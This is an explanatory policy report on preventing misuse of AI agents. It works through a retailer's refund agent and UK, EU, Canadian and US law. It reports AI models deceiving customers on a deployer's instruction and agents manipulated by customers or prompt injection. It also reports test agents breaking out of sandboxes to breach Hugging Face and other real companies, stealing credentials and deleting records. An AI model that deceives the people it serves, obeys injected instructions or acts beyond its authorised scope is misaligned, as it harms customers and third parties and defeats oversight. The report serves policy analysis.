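# Preventing the misuse of AI agents that act across software systems: the policy questions

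## What AI agents do in other software, and how they can be misused

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in other software, with little or no human direction at each step. A company might use one to handle customer complaints by looking up orders, issuing refunds and writing to customers. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with ordinary programs that turn the model's output into actions. Because such an agent can move money and change records, someone could gain by misusing it. Misuse here means a person using an agent for a harmful or unauthorised purpose, whether that person operates the agent, is one of its users or has hijacked it.

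Official definitions are sometimes broader. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) counts as agents all increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly affect the real world, including some that contain no language model. It is a foresight paper meant to prompt debate, not a statement of policy, from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. An agent uses what it finds to plan and carry out a task of several steps, so the many chatbots that can search the web do not qualify on that basis alone.

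### How an agent acts

An agent works in a loop. Someone gives a model a goal, written instructions and a list of tools. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to another program to read data or carry out an action, such as issuing a refund. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the model never runs anything itself. It produces a structured request with the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. In most cases, the customer's own program carries out the request and sends the result back to the model as text. The loop repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

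An agent's request to another program carries a credential, a kind of password that identifies whose authority the agent is using. Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, part of the payment company's documentation, describes two kinds (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). Any person or agent holding a business's secret key can do anything in its Stripe account, including issuing refunds, reading customer data and triggering payouts. With a restricted key, the business chooses "none", "read" or "write" for each kind of record, and Stripe returns an error to any request outside those settings. In Stripe's own toolkit for agents, the key's settings determine which tools the agent has. The settings don't check the reason for a request, so an agent with permission to write refunds can issue an undeserved one.

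When a system only produces text or images, a person has to take the last step. A chatbot can draft a message promising a refund, but an employee must read the draft and make the payment before any money leaves the retailer's account, and may notice that the order belongs to somebody else. If the same model is connected to a refund tool, that check is lost unless the people who built the agent put it back. The DRCF is also concerned that an agent can compare offers, accept terms and pay so quickly that the person it acts for never experiences these as separate decisions.

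### One refund, from complaint to payment

A retailer might use an agent to read order records, issue refunds and email customers. If the agent received 1,000 refund requests a day, averaging $60 each, and granted them all, it would pay out $60,000 a day. This example is invented, but the DRCF uses a similar one, a shop assistant that can also place orders, apply discounts and book deliveries.

Suppose a customer writes to a retailer that a kettle arrived cracked, and the retailer's agent handles the complaint using systems that mostly belong to others. The agent's program adds the refund policy and a list of tools to the message and sends it all to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. The model responds with a tool call to look up the order. The program queries the order database and returns the record, which shows one $60 kettle, delivered nine days ago and paid for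 by card, with no refund so far. The model then makes a tool call for a $60 refund. The program attaches the retailer's key and sends the request to the payment processor, whose software checks that the key has permission to issue refunds. Nobody at the processor knows whether the kettle was cracked. The processor sends the money back through the card network to the customer's bank and returns a confirmation. Two more tool calls mark the order as refunded and have an email service notify the customer, and then the loop stops.

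The retailer chooses how much of this happens without a person, and the DRCF describes the options on a five-level scale. A "tool" does only what someone asks it to do then, such as summarising a complaint. An "assistant" can plan a few steps and propose the next one, but leaves a person to carry it out. An "operator" completes a bounded job once somebody has authorised it, handles routine exceptions and reports back. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and considered the top two levels still largely theoretical. Agents have become more capable since then.

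The refund agent is an operator in the DRCF's sense, because somebody at the retailer authorised the job as a whole and nobody approves each payment. If an employee had to press a button for each refund, the same model would be working as an assistant. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which the DRCF cites, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. They name their five levels after the human user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their "operator" is therefore a person in close control, while the DRCF uses the word for software working largely alone.

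### Four routes to misuse

The retailer itself may misuse the agent. As the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work under its own authority, it writes the instructions and could tell the agent to refuse valid claims and give a plausible reason. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a test of whether models follow such instructions in eight areas of customer service, including retail refunds. The researchers first asked each of 18 models a neutral question to confirm that it could state what the customer was owed, and scored only the cases where it could. When told to deny the claim and give a false explanation, the models made false statements in about 69% of cases on average. When the instructions only described a business objective that favoured refusal, they did so in 24 to 25% of cases.

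Those averages hide wide variation between models. Thirteen of the models made false claims in more than 80% of the cases where they were instructed to, while GPT-5.5 made none and Claude Opus 4.8 almost none. Training seems to account for at least part of the difference, because further training on honest conversations lowered the rate of false claims when models had a business incentive to make them. The customers were simulated, and the instruction to deceive came with worked examples, so the 69% is best read as what a determined deployer could get. A less determined deployer could mislead customers more subtly. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the instructions forbid telling any customer that a refund was denied. The agent must instead say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there, so a customer who believes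 this will wait instead of complaining.

A dishonest customer may also talk the agent into a refund that the policy rules out. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a retailer with a written policy and 33 tools, and used a second AI to play customers who pressed for something the policy expressly prohibited. Each of the six models tested was given the rule, yet they failed in 28 to 48% of these conversations, compared with 12 to 29% when the simulated customer had the same aim but no prescribed method of persuasion. The failures include cases where the agent held firm but then did not complete the legitimate request that followed, and some scenarios concern other matters, such as password resets, so these rates do not measure how often money would be lost.

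If the persuasion works, the agent becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with wide permissions that someone misleads into doing something they have no right to do themselves. In this case, the customer uses the agent's permission to pay money out of the retailer's account.

An outsider can exploit the same weakness without holding a conversation. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, so that the agent follows them. The refund agent reads every message that arrives in the mailbox, including one that could tell it to send customer records to a stranger. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's system to approve it. He traces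 the problem to the way language models work. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates the company's instructions from the material they apply to.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a stranger typed commands into a web form and the database ran them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately. David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have such a fix and calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, it is sensible to assume that a successful attacker can directly use every tool the agent has. The damage to the retailer would then depend on the agent's key. A restricted key might limit the loss to refunds, whereas a full secret key would also expose customer data and payouts.

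A customer's lie can be hard to tell apart from an injected instruction. In another task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a customer comments on a support ticket that an employee had promised a full refund. The claim is false, but it contains no command, so a filter looking for hidden commands would miss it and an agent could accept it as true.

Finally, a fraudster may use their own agent to file false claims. This agent needs access only to the claim form that honest customers use, and it would work just as well against a shop staffed by human clerks. Tighter permissions on the retailer's refund agent do little to stop this, because each false claim is for a kind of refund that agent is allowed to grant. The fraudster gains cheap labour. The DRCF has a similar worry that falling costs will let people with no technical background carry out cyberattacks that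 cause widespread damage. Fifty false claims a day, at the average refund, would cost the retailer $3,000 a day while adding only 5% to its requests. If the retailer instead had its agent refuse fifty valid claims a day, it would keep the same amount, and each customer would lose $60 on average, which many would not think worth fighting over.

### When nobody intends the harm

An agent strays when it exceeds its instructions without anyone intending harm, which is distinct from misuse. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that store memories of past cases, includes an agent that has given full refunds for lost parcels and then, ignoring the returns policy, gives them to customers who signed for their goods. An agent can also refuse refunds it should give. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes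 a refund agent that does not always take account of a retailer's extended returns period.

An undeserved $60 refund looks the same in the retailer's accounts whether it came from a faulty memory, a persuasive customer or an email with injected instructions. Similarly, a customer with a valid claim sees the same refusal whether the retailer ordered it or the agent misapplied the policy. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the agent's instructions, a log of its tool calls and the material it read. The distinction matters because the threat of a penalty may deter a retailer or a fraudster, while an unintended error calls for testing and repair. Some controls, such as a daily ceiling on the refunds an agent can issue, limit the loss whatever the cause.

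### Who controls what

Five parties have some control over the refund agent.

| Party | In the example | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the AI model inside the agent | An AI company | How readily the model deceives on instruction or follows injected text; who may use the model |
| Agent supplier: builds the model into an agent and offers it to others | A seller of customer-service software | Which tools exist, what checks run before a tool call takes effect, what the log records |
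| Deployer: puts the agent to work under its own authority | The retailer | Instructions, refund policy, credentials, spending limits, review by staff |
| User: gives the agent instructions, or has it act on their behalf | The customer | What to ask for, what to tell the agent, whether to contest the outcome |
| Service owner: owns a website or system that the agent enters or calls | The payment processor, the email provider | Which credentials to accept, what each one permits, when to block it |

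One company may fill several of these positions. A large retailer that builds its own agent is both supplier and deployer, and it also owns the order database. When a fraudster runs the agent, the fraudster is the deployer and user, and the retailer is a service owner that controls its claim form and the proof it requires, but not the agent. The DRCF refers to a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split among the companies that provide models, those that build systems on them and those that deploy the result. It suggests that model developers could build the means for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, suppliers could adapt these to particular risks, and deployers could oversee the agent in operation.

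Regulators, security agencies and their critics disagree about which of these parties the law should target, and how. Some think existing law is enough, since the CMA tells retailers that a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. Others argue that current AI rules deal with generated content and finished products, and so miss the actions an agent takes in other people's software. A more technical approach is to limit what agents can reach through the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued by the Australian Signals Directorate jointly with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends this. The most far-reaching proposals would create new duties for model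 developers and a register of agents, so that an investigator could trace a harmful action to a company accountable for it.

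## Recorded cases of misuse and of agents exceeding their instructions

People on every side of this debate cite largely the same incidents, most of which became public between November 2025 and September 2026. Some involve misuse and others involve agents exceeding their instructions. The harm ranges from a games console given away for free to the theft of government records.

### Attackers who ran the agents themselves

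Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few intrusions succeeded, and the group took login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, closing the group's accounts as it found them.

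Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The human operators got it to cooperate by lying about who they were. They chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. In Anthropic's example of a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and its operator for between five and 20 minutes. Many proposals treat human approval as a safeguard, but here it kept the attackers in control of their agent and did not protect the victims. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

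Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which named no victims and could see only what the group did with Claude. A day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The report does not include the logs, so readers cannot check such figures.

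In a later case, the supposed victims dispute that any data was lost. Live Science reports that the security company Gambit found that a small group had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to breach nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit says the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. According to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts involved, and said that Claude had refused some of the requests. But Mexico's tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, and the national electoral institute had not identified one either. Anthropic's response makes it fairly certain that somebody misused the agent, but it is much less certain how much data they took.

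The attack on Taiwan in July 2026 is better documented because Taiwan's government has confirmed it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said that overseas hackers had combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). A day earlier, the Israeli security company Dream had announced that it had recovered the agents' entire workspace and used it to reconstruct four days of activity. The Financial Times reported the loss of at least 85 government accounts and more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The attackers then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

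The Financial Times credited Dream with detecting the intrusion first, while the ministry says its own monitoring unit detected it in July and that warnings went out from 20 July. The ministry gave no figures for what the hackers took, and Dream declined to show Blanchard and Satter its data. Blanchard and Satter quote Cris Thomas, a security researcher who cautions against exaggerating what the agents did alone, since "a capable operator" had to choose the targets and set the objective.

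Ordinary criminals are using agents too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign by a suspected financially motivated attacker who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot and some written instructions, and the agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. They also troubleshot problems without an operator.

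In all four cases the attacker was the deployer, so safeguards controlled by the deployer could not have protected the victims. Anthropic could at least close accounts. It is less clear who could have cut off the attacker's access in Taiwan, because anyone can run an open-source agent on their own computer. The company behind the model that the agent calls might still be able to do so.

### Customers who talked an agent out of its stock

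A more familiar danger for a retailer with a refund agent is that a customer will talk the agent into something it shouldn't do. Anthropic tested this at a small shop in its own San Francisco office. The software developer Willison, in *Project Vend*, describes how Anthropic and a company called Andon Labs connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a vending machine, named the model Claudius and told it to make a profit. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, partly because employees goaded Claudius into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

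In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried a newer version. Claudius began with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The Journal's reporter recounts in an article carried by To Vima that within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that staff had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes". Slashdot's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* puts it at more than $1,000 in three weeks.

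Two controls failed to prevent this. The $80 limit applied to Claudius's purchases, but most of the damage came from its prices, which reporters persuaded it to set at zero. Anthropic had also added a second AI, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. The Decoder reports that when staff staged a fake board resolution, both agents accepted it without question. A supervisor built on the same kind of model can accept the same forged document, so it adds less protection than a second person with access to the real board minutes would.

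Anthropic had invited the newsroom's reporters to test the agent, and they were trying to break it, not commit fraud, so the trial is weak evidence of how ordinary customers behave. Its results are consistent with those from the simulated retailer in *TACT-Bench*. Claudius became profitable in the second phase of Anthropic's own experiment, which used later models, better tools and new shops in New York and London, but The Decoder notes that people could still manipulate it. A business might accept a profitable agent that can be manipulated if the losses stay small, as they did in a shop with one vending machine, but the retailer's refund agent could lose far more.

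### Instructions planted by an outsider

An agent can be hijacked even when its deployer and user are both acting in good faith. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* covers weaknesses that researchers at the security firm Tenable found in Gemini, Google's AI assistant. One affected Gemini Cloud Assist, which works with customers' systems on Google's cloud. An attacker could have used prompt injection to make it steal data, with little or no need to deceive the victim directly.

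Google has fixed the weaknesses, and Tenable's work was a demonstration, so there are no losses to report. It showed that a widely used assistant had these weaknesses, but not that criminals had found them first. The fixes closed only particular routes of attack. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a reliable fix, researchers and criminals will probably keep finding others.

### Models that entered outside systems during tests

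The best-known cases of agents exceeding their instructions come from model developers' own tests of how well a model can break into computer systems. In each case, the model broke into systems that belonged to a third party.

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no internet access for these tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents found flaws in an internal software service, used the service to get online and turned it into a message board for sharing discoveries. Many of the agents were stuck on their tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. The agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers.

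From 11 July 2026 the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. According to ITPro, Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. None of this raised the agents' scores. Many already had the answer they needed and carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark it.

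Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it could tell that an autonomous system of agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but not which model was behind them. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company came forward publicly on 21 July. Proposed registers of agents are meant to help with this kind of identification, although an internal model that its developer believed to be offline might not have been listed.

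OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity disabled the software service in early July, the security staff who rebuilt it cleared the message board without knowing its significance. Within days, the agents had made another.

Several agents described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning and refused to join in. One wrote that it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. This is close to prompt injection, except that the text the agent obeyed came from another agent.

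OpenAI had run the tests without the protections it gives customers. In later experiments, it found that the standard ChatGPT set-up, with its usual instructions, cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. On that evidence, the incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would attack infrastructure, but a better one to what a capable model can do without the protections, which a determined attacker would also try to remove.

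OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and in September it published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The same outside company, Irregular, had built all the exercises. Claude was told that it should break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open.

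| Claude model | What it did outside the exercise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for software written in the Python language | 15 systems ran the package in about an hour; the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
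| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | No worse than the other three, on Anthropic's preliminary assessment |

Among these cases, Opus 4.7's deletions come closest to tampering with records. Anthropic's July report described the data that the model had taken, and the September study added that it had deleted some. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic security checks, by contrast, removed the malicious package.

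Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because it had told the models that everything was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the attack, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that the company was real and assumed that it was a permitted target. When the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

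It is unclear whether these agents exceeded their instructions. None of the prompts stated which systems were in bounds, so the models broke no written limit, but a human tester would have understood that an exercise against an invented company did not extend to a real one. Anthropic suggests that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, which puts part of the fault with whoever wrote the instructions.

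Newer models seem to do better, but still not well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the 30% figure may not apply to real systems. Anthropic also tested the filters that screen its released models and found that one would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as simulated.

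Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave it internet access. The institute gave this access deliberately, whereas other incidents involved accidental connections.

Irregular's exercises also led to incidents involving Meta and Google. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that one of its models exploited a weakness in an outside service after Irregular inadvertently gave the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta has stressed that the model did not escape a sandbox or carry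 out a sophisticated attack.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026 using passwords it had guessed or found in public. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model had treated the sites as part of the test and stopped each time it identified them as real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). A spokesperson for the supplier, Irregular, said that the same problem had affected other AI laboratories and that the company has since fixed it. The supplier's mistake had exposed outsiders to the models of at least three developers, none of which had caught the open connection beforehand.

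### How much misuse goes unrecorded

Cases like these show what can happen, but not how often it does. Anthropic's first review comes closest to giving a rate, with six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But those runs were exercises in which the developer had told the model to attack something and had switched off its usual protections. The figure can't be used to estimate how often a retailer's refund agent makes undeserved payments. That would require knowing how many such agents are in use, how many requests they handle and how many of their payments are undeserved. The last is the hardest to find out, because an agent that accepts a false claim records it as valid.

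Detection depends largely on which records an investigator has. A model developer can at least go back through the records of its own tests, but it may still miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, guided by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth break-in, which had taken place in January. A developer sees only part of what happens when a customer uses its model alongside other software, and may see nothing if an attacker runs an open model on private machines. Dream could reconstruct the Taiwan campaign in detail because it had recovered the agents' workspace, but most victims will not have that evidence.

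Companies also choose whether to disclose a case. Irregular says it notified the affected laboratories in late July. Anthropic published within days, while Google confirmed its case in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google in its headline of keeping quiet for months. Security firms such as Dream and Gambit, by contrast, have an incentive to publicize alarming discoveries, which are good for business. A retailer that finds its agent has been paying false claims has little reason to disclose it, because the news would invite more of them.

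## The case that existing law already covers agents

People who think existing law is enough argue that it should apply to what someone does and how it affects others, whatever tool they use. Breaking into a government database and lying to a shop to get money were crimes long before AI agents existed, and consumer law has long required shops to honour valid refund claims, whether a clerk or a computer handles them. On this view, an agent's act is its deployer's act, and legislators don't need to pass a new statute.

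The argument rests partly on incentives. A retailer decides whether to use a refund agent, writes its instructions, sets its spending limits and keeps the wages it saves. It can also test the agent and insure against its mistakes more easily than any customer can. If the law treated an agent's autonomy as an excuse, a retailer could shed liability by replacing clerks with software, and could reduce its liability further by supervising the software less.

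A statute about agents would also need to define them, and existing definitions, including the DRCF's, vary in breadth. A ten-line script that wrongly refuses every claim made after 14 days does the same harm as an agent that misreads the returns policy. If a new law covered only the agent, people harmed by the script would have fewer rights than people harmed by the agent, and companies would have a reason to design their software to fall outside the definition.

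Neely (2026), who advises companies on governance, argues in *AI agents* that existing law already covers most of the harms from agents. Neely concludes that executives should enforce it and write down who answers for each agent's actions.

### What a retailer must already do

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took this approach in guidance it published in March 2026 and revised in October. The March version treats even an agent bought from a supplier like an employee, so a retailer has to check that the supplier took appropriate steps to train the agent to comply with consumer law. The retailer may break the law if it doesn't check.

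The retailer should test the agent before launch and fix any weaknesses it finds. After launch, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent makes mistakes that could break the law, the retailer should change its instructions or workflow quickly, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. The retailer should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

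Refunds are one of the CMA's examples, and the cracked kettle shows why they are harder to handle correctly than they look. Suppose the retailer sells online in Britain. The kettle arrived nine days ago, and under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 a customer can generally return faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days. If the kettle was fine and the customer changed their mind, the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 allow 14 days from delivery to cancel. On day 20 that customer has no statutory right to a refund, but has a contractual one if the retailer advertises a 60-day returns period.

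An agent that applied the 14-day limit to everyone would decide the cracked kettle case correctly, but only by luck. It would wrongly refuse the customer who changed their mind on day 20, and anyone who reported a fault that day. The CMA wants the reviewer to look for such errors by checking that each decision reflects the nature of the request and any differences in time limits or amounts due.

The guidance does not specify how many exchanges the reviewer should read. Suppose the agent decides 1,000 requests a day and gets ten wrong, and the reviewer reads 50 of them at random each day. The chance of seeing at least one error is about 40% on any day and about 97% over a week. By the end of that week the agent has decided around 70 requests wrongly, worth $4,200 at the average refund. Regular review can catch a recurring fault fairly soon, but most of the affected customers will get their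 money only if the retailer rechecks earlier decisions.

### The regulators' joint position

The CMA wrote for businesses that use agents to deal with customers, but customers are also starting to use their own agents, which can shop or complain for them. On 30 October 2026 the four DRCF regulators published a joint statement on these personal AI agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. It sets out how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to the agents, what each regulator is already doing and how the regulators will work together.

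The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that one agent can concern all four regulators. An agent is therefore unlikely to fall outside every regulator's remit, but a retailer may have to explain the same incident to several of them.

The regulators followed the statement with a letter to ministers on 16 November. The DRCF says the letter sets out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the letter's complaint that firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". He welcomes the regulators' position but points out that they are mainly concerned with consumers. As far as he knows, no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf, where a mistake could do much more harm than a small purchase gone wrong.

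Singapore takes a similar approach to people who use personal agents. Its cyber and digital agencies warned on 6 November that users remain responsible for how they use these tools, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026). Users may be liable for what an agent does, depending on the circumstances and the applicable law.

### When an agent changes records or makes decisions about people

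A refund agent handles names, addresses and order histories, so its deployer must also comply with data protection law. The retailer is normally the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes the position that personal information processed by agents remains fully subject to the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

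The GDPR requires a controller to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. If the agent marks the kettle order as refunded when no money has left the account, the customer can have the record corrected, normally within a month of asking. The ICO accepts that how accurate the data must be may depend on the risk of harm. It also warns that supplying a model with reference documents, or having it reason step by step, can improve accuracy but does not prevent fabricated output.

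Controllers must also keep data secure. If an email with injected instructions led the agent to alter customers' records or send them to a stranger, the retailer would probably have suffered a personal data breach, because the legal definition includes unlawful alteration as well as theft. The retailer would have to notify the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. These duties apply even if nobody at the retailer intended the harm.

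Further rules apply when software alone makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The EU's GDPR permits this only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can have a human review the decision, give their own view and contest it. The data protection authority CNIL enforces these rights in France. The UK relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so British organisations no longer need one of the three grounds for most such decisions. They must still inform people and let them contest the outcome and obtain human review. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

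Refusing a $60 refund probably isn't significant enough to trigger these rules for most customers. Closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might be, particularly if other shops learned of it. The retailer could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve every closure unread, because the UK test is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The EU's highest court similarly held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend.

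The ICO has begun asking how agents' developers meet these obligations. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, including cases in which agents reached external systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". But as Neely points out, these are enquiries, and the ICO has not found anyone in breach.

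The ICO announced the enquiries on 8 October 2026 and opened a call for evidence on agents the same day. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document that sets out how the regulator currently interprets the law and asks organisations how they comply. The document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. In November the ICO applied the same law to online advertising in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), which also covers retailers' chat services and agents that act for consumers.

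### A chatbot's promise and a 1999 statute

Courts and legislators had dealt with parts of this problem before today's agents existed. The best-known ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid full price to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

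In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. It reasoned that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

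The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information, whereas a refund agent moves money. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, not because a deployer is liable for everything its software does. A retailer that had tested and monitored its agent could argue that it had taken reasonable care. But that argument would not defeat a claim for the cracked kettle, because the right to a refund for faulty goods does not depend on how careful the seller was.

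American law has dealt with a related question, whether software can make a contract, since 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Its definition of an electronic agent covers a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person's review, which fits the refund agent well. Section 14 lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. It also lets an electronic agent form a contract with a person.

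The drafters explain in their official comments that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also considered that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Supporters of existing law can fairly cite this as evidence that a rule written without today's technology in mind can still cover it.

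Suppose a customer's own agent complains about the kettle, and the retailer's agent offers $40 if the customer keeps it. If the customer's agent accepts, the exchange can form a contract under section 14, even though neither the customer nor anyone at the retailer has read it. Other law determines whether the customer had authorised the agent to settle for less than $60, and what the terms of the contract are.

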